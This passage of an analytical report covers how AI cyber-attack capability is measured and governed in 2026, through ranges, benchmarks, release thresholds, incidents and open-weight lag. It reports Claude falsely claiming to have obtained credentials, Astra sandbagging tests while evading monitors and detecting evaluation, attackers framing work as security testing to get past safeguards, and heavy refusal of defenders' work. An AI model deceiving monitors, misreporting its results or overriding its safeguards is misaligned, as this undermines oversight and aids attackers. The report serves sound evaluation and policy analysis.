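No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage quadruples because the increases multiply. Errors also multiply, so if experts overestimated each of the five changed factors by 25%, the total would be about three times too high.

The weakest assumption is that a benchmark score is informative about every step. Cybench and BountyBench have no defenders, so an expert who knows a model's scores still has to guess how AI affects the chance of detection. Suppose agents work fast but set off more alarms, and the chance of spreading undetected falls to 10% instead of rising to 30%. The expected damage with AI is then $27 million, only about a third more than without it, instead of four times as much.

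Now that Cybench is close to saturated, a risk model that relies on it would assign much the same risk to AI models with very different abilities. Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the effect of AI as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the strongest models.

Estimates in words can also become outdated. In 2024, the NCSC published a table estimating how much AI would help with each stage of an attack. It expected AI to significantly improve novices' phishing but not their lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others. That may have been right at the time, but by 2026 agents could move laterally on AISI's ranges without human help.

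### Evidence from real attacks

Real incidents can show whether attackers use these abilities, although investigators often cannot tell how much AI contributed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, although Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to do authorised security testing.

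Anthropic could see its own model's activity, so the evidence that the attackers used AI is strong. Outsiders could not check the 80–90% figure. Even if it is accurate, it measures how much of the work the AI did, not how many of the break-ins would have failed without it.

By June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) was warning that AI had already made intrusions more efficient, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The NCSC observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models, as ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reported. The intelligence agencies published little of the evidence behind these statements.

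The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns ARTEX, a scaffold for security testing that a developer released publicly in July. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that criminals and other attackers had used it since at least August. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and several agents carry out the steps. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another campaign targeted customers of a cloud backup service and gave attackers access to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations.

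ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to outside ones. Consoles that attackers controlled mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to the models' capabilities, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when users present the work as security testing. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon observed a campaign in which agents stole keys to AI services and used them to run the search for more keys at other people's expense.

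AI's part in these campaigns is well established, because investigators examined the attackers' own tools, but the scale is less certain. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and others are probably hidden behind firewalls. The security company Censys counted about 1,500 consoles and found that roughly 10% also ran at least one other tool common in attacks, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*.

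Three governments or public bodies linked AI to attacks on their own systems in late 2026, with different degrees of confidence.

| Target | What officials said about AI | What they had not established publicly |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, October | Confirmed the misuse of a publicly available AI tool | Which tool, and who used it |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, November | The prime minister said AI tools enabled the attack | Which tools, and the evidence for their use |
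| Canadian government, November | The activity "appears" to involve AI-enabled tools | Whether AI was certainly involved, which tools, and who used them |

The Commission's statement is the firmest, since its spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed the use of AI, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He did not name the tool. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites Politico as saying that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, had identified it as ARTEX. CERT-EU had separately said similar attacks on the bodies it protects very probably involved ARTEX.

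British Prime Minister Burnham went further than the department, which had reported only that a cyberattack forced some services offline, according to AFP's *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026). Canada's foreign minister used cautious wording about a breach of the system that issues export permits. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) notes that her government did not link the breach to the British or European attacks. The three attacks, which occurred within two months, are therefore not necessarily part of one campaign.

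Reported attacks also rose. BolNews cites a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many of which reported 30% to 100% more breach activity than a year earlier. The rise coincided with the spread of ARTEX, but breach counts don't show which breaches involved AI, and the firms may profit from concern about attacks. BolNews also lists recent intrusions at several US agencies but gives no evidence that the attackers used AI.

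### Do tests without defenders exaggerate the danger?

Sceptics point out that the best-known results come from networks where nobody was trying to stop the agent. The Record noted that AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview therefore left it unclear how the model would do against a well-defended network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the Zero Energy result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team either. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* gives the sceptics some support, reporting that ARTEX's noisy traffic may set off alarms.

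Many real networks are easier targets than the simulated ones. AISI and its partners reviewed Zero Energy's design for weaknesses, whereas many companies don't know every system they have connected to the internet. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in June 2026 that many serious incidents still happened because basic protections were missing, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that in November he blamed the expected rise in attacks on long-tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit at scale, not on new methods. ARTEX does particularly well against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. Alarms also help little if the attacker finishes before anyone responds.

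The two arguments partly concern different targets. Suppose attackers use an agent against 10,000 organisations. Defenders always stop it at 9,000 of them, and it succeeds against 20% of the other 1,000. There are 200 victims, even though the overall success rate is only 2%. The same agent might score 100% on a range without defenders and zero on one with excellent defenders. Estimating the number of victims from either score would also require knowing how many organisations have weak defences.

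The sceptics' caution is justified for a bank with a capable security team, because current range results are little help in predicting whether it would stop an attack. The reply to the sceptics is stronger on the total number of victims, because attackers can look for the weakest networks. In the ARTEX campaigns, for example, the attackers mostly used cheap models against overlooked systems. Tests of inexpensive open models on ordinary, badly maintained networks would therefore probably be more informative about present attacks than another test of a frontier model.

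## Using the measurements: release decisions and public warnings

Developers have to decide how to release a model before they know how attackers will use it, so they rely partly on test results. Government agencies use similar results to decide what to tell organisations that may be attacked.

### How a threshold works

A company first defines a level of ability that it considers dangerous. It then runs relevant tests, judges from the results whether the model has reached that level, and applies the protections its policy requires for it.

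The judgement is hard to avoid because companies define most thresholds in words, and no test score is equivalent to them. The Frontier Model Forum describes two alternatives. A company could set a limit on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, or on the risk itself, which is closer to what matters but hard to estimate. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two and are the most common type for cyber risks.

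The table quotes three companies' thresholds. OpenAI's wording dates from September 2026. The other two come from a list that the Forum published in February 2026, so the companies may have changed them since.

| Company | Threshold | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical (either condition is enough) | Developing working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help; or carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a high-level goal |
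| Anthropic | Cyber Operations | The ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |

OpenAI's conditions concern what a model can do alone against a well-protected target, which can be tested in a laboratory. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns additional harm in the world, which no capability test measures. A model that let novices extort money from thousands of badly protected hospitals might therefore reach Google DeepMind's threshold without meeting either of OpenAI's conditions. To apply its threshold, Google DeepMind would need something like the risk models of Murray and colleagues, which involve a lot of guesswork. Anthropic's threshold covers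 both models that act alone and models that help people.

A cyber range can test fairly directly for the outcome Meta chose, which is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice. But the test still depends on what counts as best practice, and the Forum found little agreement about that.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI does not set a common level either. Companies that sign it must assess their most capable models for four risks, including cyber offence, but each company defines its own risk tiers.

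### The evidence for calling GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High, the level below Critical. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September, less than seven months after the first High designation, it declared Astra Critical.

Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest part of that evidence because OpenAI suspected contamination. In one of the benchmark's 41 tasks, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead exploited a different published flaw from memory.

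OpenAI therefore built the version labelled June–August 2026 from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so Astra could not have remembered them. Astra scored much lower on this version. During these tests, it also found and used two zero-days.

OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra two real targets, a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents it could direct). The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

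These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without expert guidance. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, as OpenAI's first condition requires, because the experts reported on only two. OpenAI also published conflicting results from Irregular. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ because Irregular's agents had no public internet access, or because the testers defined "hardened" differently.

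The Zero Energy result in December is more direct evidence about the second condition, an end-to-end attack from a high-level goal, but the network was a simulation without active defenders. The result also came three months after the designation, so OpenAI made its September decision on incomplete evidence, although the later result makes that decision look more reasonable.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the warning. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and a warning that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may attract those customers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) suggest in *Sovereign by necessity* that some developers' announcements of dangerous capabilities are part of a wider effort to promote their models. This possible motive is a good reason to want outside tests. AISI's tests later confirmed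 that Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the motive is not much of a reason to dismiss the designation.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

From early August, OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra, although it had not concluded that the model was Critical. It encrypted the checkpoints, monitored every run in which the model used tools, and paused work that did not comply. In effect, a model gets the protections of the higher level unless evidence shows that it belongs at a lower one.

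Such a rule makes sense when a missed danger costs much more than an unnecessary precaution. Suppose a company thinks a model is above the threshold with probability $p$. Protections would cost $F$ if they turned out to be unnecessary, and their absence would cost $M$ if they turned out to be needed. The company should add them if $pM>(1-p)F$, which means

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If $M$ is 19 times $F$, the company should act at any probability above 5%, even if the model is probably below the threshold. OpenAI did not publish a probability in August, so outsiders could not tell how close the case was.

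Failed tests seldom rule a capability out. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's Elite class. If those seven were a random sample of such targets, the result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to $1-0.05^{1/7}$, or about 35%. A model might also fail because it is holding back. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught by the company's monitors. This makes a low score less reassuring, although the finding comes from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring and is not evidence that Astra held back on cyber tasks.

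Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and held back a large training run until 28 August, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. After the release, the restrictions also affected people doing legitimate work. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. Only a small group of testers initially had access for advanced security work, though OpenAI planned to include more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

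The company measured how much difference that access makes. With its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which security staff simulate an attack on their own organisation, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The default safeguards are meant to keep attackers from getting proof-of-concept exploits, but they also restrict defenders without approval, who use them to check whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

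A developer that waits for proof takes a different risk, because it cannot recall exploits that users have already built. It can still tighten access to a closed model after release, but not to an open-weight one.

The rule also doesn't specify when to relax restrictions. If tests can never show that a model is safe enough, a restriction that began as a precaution may become permanent. OpenAI says it plans to recalibrate its safeguards and expand access, but it has not published what test result would lead it to do so.

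### GPT-6.2 Astra and tighter limits

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Both meet the Critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the 17th. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that on the flaws from June–August 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier summary gave GPT-6 Astra 39%, but OpenAI notes that its figures for older models can change between publications, so it is safer to compare the two scores published together.

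GPT-6.2 Sol scored 50.5%, almost as high as GPT-6.2 Astra, and costs a quarter as much per token. Policies that focus on a company's most expensive model could therefore miss much of the risk. OpenAI avoided this by giving both models the same designation.

Using GPT-6.2 Astra, Irregular again found previously unknown flaws, including one that let a malicious phone app read private data without permission. The model did not break into any fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Because Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's policy, only the test scores, not the designation, show how much more capable GPT-6.2 Astra is than its predecessor.

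The new models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. Infobae reports that this makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. An ordinary defender who upgraded to the more capable model could therefore get less help. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. This makes it harder to judge from tests how the model will behave in ordinary use.

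Governments can also restrict a release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The reported reason for the licence requirement was that the models could find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, an ability that defenders in those countries could also have used.

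### From test results to official advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre used range results in a public warning on 30 March 2026. It reported that in 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per full attempt. It added that no public model had finished the attack and that the models' activity was fairly easy to detect. But in April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the attack, which is called The Last Ones.

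On 23 June, CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* reported on a joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber agencies, which expected frontier models to exceed what the industry was prepared for and urged governments and businesses to act quickly. A repost of the agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* gives their timescale as "not years, it is months".

The statement made the urgency clear, but it is hard to check as a forecast because the agencies did not say which attack on what kind of target would prove them right. The spread of ARTEX from August and the Zero Energy result in December are consistent with it, but many less serious events would have been too.

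The NCSC's annual review in November was somewhat more specific. According to techUK's summary, *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC considers it likely that by 2028 a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware, and it expects states to be able to use AI in their cyber operations by then. Anthropic had already attributed such an operation to the Chinese state in 2025, so the forecast in the full review presumably concerns more advanced or more routine use.

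Responding to the Zero Energy result on 1 December, the NCSC said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A cyber risk assessment last done in 2025 is therefore probably out of date. On AISI's earlier trend alone, time horizons would have grown almost sixfold in a year.

Much of the advice concerns things that an organisation can do without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. Infosecurity Magazine lists the steps:

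- disconnect services that don't need the internet;
- know which systems are connected and who is responsible for them;
- watch continuously for suspicious activity;
- be able to isolate and restore a compromised system while essential services keep running;
- protect administrators' accounts, use passkeys and keep tested backups.

This fits the test result fairly well. The agents on Zero Energy started inside the network and found routes that its reviewers had missed, so patching known flaws would not necessarily have stopped them. Monitoring and isolation might have stopped them, but AISI did not test either. NCSC New Zealand also tells organisations to expect that someone will break in.

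Agencies can also give defenders the tools directly. TechUK reports that Project DROMOS, an NCSC scheme that uses frontier AI to search government code, found hundreds of potential flaws during its pilot. TechUK does not say how many were real.

### The open-weight lag as warning time

While only closed models have a cyber ability, their developers can restrict its use and defenders can prepare for it. The time until an open-weight model catches up is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research's separate estimate of 5.7 months falls within the newer range.

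AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by testing an open-weight model, looking for an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between their releases. It used 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and up to ten runs on The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
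| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

The last row does not fit the headline lag of four to seven months. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not a frontier model for cyber tasks, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on the range. The headline figure is the lag of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Defenders need this figure because attackers can choose which model to download.

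AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. The lag estimates are also coarse because the matching model has to be one that a company released. A small change in scores can produce a different match and shift the estimate by months.

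An open-weight model can also be less capable but much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts could make up for a low success rate against many weak targets, but they would not help with a step that V4-Pro can never complete.

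How far Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July, lags depends on the measure. In AISI and CAISI's joint assessment, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, about as far as Opus 4.6 had in AISI's April test, which puts it five months behind. It also completed one run, which would put it only about three months behind Mythos Preview. But the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

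Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It did not produce a full exploit on any task. That result can't be used to estimate its lag, because every older model that also produced none would be an equally good match.

The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the model's parameters. Defenders who first learned of the danger from that assessment had very little time to prepare, although earlier results for closed models had given defenders several months' warning.

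If AISI's lag for open-weight models holds, one could match GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, between early January and early April 2027. The older lag of six to ten months would make that early March to early July. These dates are only extrapolations, and AISI's caution about the April 2026 jumps also applies to Astra's jump.

The public had only part of that time to prepare. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical designation at the start of September, but AISI's Zero Energy result and the NCSC's advice came about three months later. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, an organisation that began preparing on 1 December would have one to four months left. It could disconnect unneeded services in that time, but it might not be able to replace an old system it cannot patch.

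## Keeping the measurements current

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and Irregular had been working on FrontierCyber for about six months when it introduced the suite. If models' time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they slightly more than double in five months, so a test that was hard enough when work began may be too easy by the time it is finished.

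### How long a suite lasts

If models stay on a steady trend, testers can estimate how long a suite of tasks will last:

$$\text{expected life}=\text{doubling time}\times\log_2\frac{\text{longest task}}{\text{present horizon}}$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left before the horizon reaches the longest task. In AISI's narrow cyber suite, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, or 720 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The longest task is 45 times the horizon, so the horizon would reach it after 5.5 doublings. The table shows how the suite's life depends on the doubling time and the starting horizon.

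| 80% horizon at the start | Doublings left | Life at 8 months per doubling | Life at 4.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes (Sonnet 4.5) | 5.5 | 44 months | 26 months |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 29 months | 17 months |
| 4 hours | 1.6 | 13 months | 7 months |

AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025. Counting from that release, the suite should have lasted until late 2027 even at the faster rate.

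Part of the error may come from starting with Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best cyber models of its time. A stronger model would have had a longer horizon and fewer doublings left, so starting with one would have shortened the estimate. But to explain the whole gap, the best model of September 2025 would have needed an 80% horizon of more than four hours. That is hard to believe, because Lyptus measured a 50% horizon of only 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months later. Progress must therefore have been faster than the trend, or the six long tasks were easier for AI than their human times suggest.

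The rule also overestimated how long Cybench would last. In 2024, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, and the longest task had taken almost 25 hours. That gap is 7.1 doublings, which would take 33 months at 4.7 months each. Meserole told Congress that Mythos Preview had completed every task, which it did no more than 28 months after the benchmark came out. Cybench's tasks are public, so models may have completed them sooner by memorising solutions.

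Another reason to treat the rule as an upper limit is that a suite becomes imprecise before the horizon reaches its longest task. To locate a horizon precisely, testers need plenty of tasks that the model sometimes fails. If they want some tasks at least four times as long as the horizon, they lose two doublings, and the 26 months become 16.

### The price of longer tasks

Making the longest task twice as long adds only one doubling time to a suite's life, but it doubles the cost of timing an expert on that task. Suppose the best models have a horizon of 12 hours when a team starts building a suite, which takes five months and should then last two years. Over those 29 months, the horizon would double about 6.2 times at AISI's rate, so the longest task would have to take an expert about 860 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. At $100 an hour, timing one expert on that task would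 cost about $86,000, compared with $1,200 for a 12-hour task. A suite also needs several long tasks, preferably with more than one expert for each.

Testers can save money by asking experts to estimate the times, as AISI did for most of its tasks, but estimates are probably least reliable for the longest tasks because few people have done them. Testers could also divide a long task into stages and time a different expert on each. The experts could work at the same time, but each would start from a correct solution to the previous stage. The total would probably be too low, because it would leave out the days that one person might lose following a wrong idea from an early stage.

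### The failed prediction for Zero Energy

Engadget reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Zero Energy may never have been too hard for every released model. AISI says it built its harder ranges after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April. If Zero Energy was one of them, the five months of work on it could hardly have ended before September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could solve the range, on 3 September, probably before AISI had finished building it.

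The suite-life rule could not have helped, because it requires an estimate of how long an expert would take to follow a route to the goal, and the designers knew of no route. They had to judge the difficulty themselves. Their judgement may have been slightly better than the result suggests, since the misconfigured router let the agents skip the first part of the attack. But AISI had made its prediction about a range it believed to be secure, and any such prediction has to allow for mistakes by the builders.

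One failed prediction is weak evidence about the quality of AISI's forecasts. The institute could build a record by publishing a probability for each new range before testing any model on it, for example a 20% chance that some model will solve it within six months. After a dozen ranges, readers could check whether events AISI gave a 20% chance had happened about a fifth of the time.

### Getting access to a model in time

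Even a good test gives no warning if testers get the model too late. On 30 November, AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). According to Inc. Russia, they warn that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers may therefore learn late what the models can do.

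*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, adds that some of these internal models have no safeguards and that developers have deliberately trained some to be as dangerous as possible. It says these models receive little or no outside scrutiny. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI attributed mainly to an unreleased research model, shows that a model can do harm outside a company before any outsider has tested it.

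Internal use before release can also distort a trend. Suppose a company releases one model a month after finishing it and, a year later, releases another that it finished four months earlier. It finished the models nine months apart, but a chart of release dates shows a gap of twelve. If ability doubled every 4.7 months between the completion dates, the chart would show a doubling time of 6.3 months. A constant delay would leave the doubling time correct, but outsiders' view of the frontier would always be out of date.

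Developers could reduce the problem by giving outside testers each model when internal use begins. According to Inc. Russia, AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering monitoring, risk management and openness about automated AI research. Voluntary standards depend on companies' cooperation, which AISI doesn't always get. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic worried officials by declining to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, a government spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the earlier Mythos 5 in September, about three months after its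 release, following months of talks.

When a model has no published score, outsiders often cannot tell whether its developer refused access or AISI tested it without publishing the result. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister answered that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government could list the models AISI has tested without revealing any scores, although companies may not want competitors to know about unreleased models.

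Testers who get access may not have it for long. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a week before its release. A median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so one copy of the range could have completed only about six such runs in four days, though AISI presumably ran several copies at once. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so each copy could have completed only two in the same time. Short access periods also leave little time to fix a fault such as the router error and repeat the runs. As tasks get longer, testers will need longer access or more copies of the range, but extra copies won't help if one run takes longer than the access period.

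### New checkpoints and withdrawn models

A developer can improve a model without changing its name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A chart that plots the newer checkpoint's score at the original release date makes progress appear earlier than it happened. Testers can avoid this by plotting each checkpoint separately at its own date.

Developers sometimes withdraw an old model before anyone can run it on a new test, which is why Peters's series has no GPT-4. Better methods cannot fill such gaps later, so testers would ideally run a new suite on every model that is about to be withdrawn. Developers could also keep old versions available to approved testers. This would use some of their computing capacity and require them to keep old software working, but a tester would need each model for only a few days at a time.

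Open-weight models offer a cheaper partial solution. Anyone who has saved a copy of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 can run exactly the same model years later, so these models can serve as fixed reference points for new suites. They cannot replace missing frontier models, because they were months behind the frontier when they came out.

### Harder ranges and active defenders

AISI first responded to saturation by building harder ranges. One of these, Zero Energy, separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but the Astra models' success rates did not show which of the two was better. The range took five months of work and no longer shows how far the best models can go.

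Mathur reports that AISI plans a strengthened version of Zero Energy that will also close the accidental opening. Strengthening an existing range should take less time than building a new one. Testers could close the route used in each solution and count how many times agents find another. However, each repair would change the test, so testers would have to rerun older models on it. The range would also become increasingly tailored to stopping models that had already solved it, and less like an ordinary company network.

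Active defenders would make ranges harder in a way that matters for real attacks, but AISI had not added them by December. Irregular has evidence that models still have room to improve at avoiding detection. In its older single-skill challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

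This suggests that penalising noisy attacks would keep a range useful for longer. The evidence is not conclusive, because two models can both score about 50% if half the tasks are broken or unusually hard. Active defenders also need updating, and changing the defender, like changing the network, means new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Testers can use real, well-protected software instead of inventing ever harder puzzles. FrontierCyber does this, and its 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved after Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Software companies also keep strengthening their products, so the targets can become harder without any work by the testers.

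Irregular can use either the latest build of a program, which differs from the one that earlier models attacked, or a fixed older build, whose flaws gradually become public. Either way, testers have to rerun the older models whenever a new model comes out, which takes time and requires that the older models still be available.

An easier approach is to keep a benchmark's format and replace the security flaws in it with newer ones. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version. On the version with flaws from June to August 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 22 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark could again measure improvement.

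A model trained after August may have read about the flaws in the current set, so the developer will need a new set to test it, and each new set will age in the same way. The sets may also differ in difficulty, and the developer can only check this by running some of the same models on both. noze lists a score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym, whose 898 flaws are public. A large, difficult public benchmark can evidently remain useful for a while, though contamination becomes more likely with time.

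### Cost and time once success is certain

When two models always succeed, testers can compare the cost and time of each success. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run was about 2.6 times cheaper and 2.8 times faster than GPT-6 Astra's. These measures can still show improvement after success rates reach 100%, because cost and time can keep falling. The lower cost also matters in practice, because an attacker with a fixed budget could afford more than twice as many attempts.

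OpenAI released the two models 75 days apart, so the cost per success halved about every eight weeks. Extrapolating from this would be a mistake, because the estimate is based on only two models from one company and one network. OpenAI also sets the price of its tokens, and if it halved that price tomorrow, the cost per success would halve without any change in the model. Running time depends on the speed of the company's servers. Testers should therefore report tokens as well as dollars and hours, although a token from a larger model takes more computing to produce.

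Runs of the same model also vary a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost less than a third as much as its median run, so a comparison based on a few runs could be badly wrong. A lower cost may also mean only that a model has become quicker at finding the same routes, not that it could solve a harder network.

Cost per success cannot replace success rates across a whole series, because it is undefined for a model that never succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that a success would cost more than AISI spent on the failed attempts. Testers can start a cost series when a model first solves a test and continue it after the success rate reaches 100%.

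### Joining an old series to a new one

Testers can continue a trend on a new suite if they run some of the same models on both suites. Suppose two models have horizons of 1 and 2 hours on the old suite and 1.5 and 3 hours on the new one. Both horizons are 1.5 times as long on the new suite, so testers can multiply the old series by 1.5 and continue it with the new results. If the horizons on the new suite were instead 1.5 and 8 hours, no single factor would work, and the two suites would probably require different skills.

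The models used to link two suites must solve some tasks and fail others on both. The three models that AISI ran on Zero Energy could not provide this link, because one failed every time and the others always succeeded. Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on both its old challenges and FrontierCyber, which is the right design, but GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on two groups of old challenges, and those scores show only a minimum level of ability. Testers therefore need to introduce a new suite while the best models still fail a good part of the old one. This means paying for two suites while the old one still seems to work.

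Errors also build up over several joins. If each of four joins overestimates the conversion factor by 20%, the last part of the series will be about twice as high as it should be. That would look like an extra 4.7 months of progress on AISI's trend. Errors in different directions partly cancel, and using more shared models makes each join more accurate.

A test suite that the strongest models have outgrown is still useful for weaker ones. Irregular points out that saturated benchmarks can compare smaller models and reveal when a new version has lost an ability. AISI used its older tasks to estimate how far open-weight models lag. According to CAISI, four closed models had already solved The Last Ones when Kimi K3 did, but the range still showed that the best of those four solved it far more often than Kimi K3.

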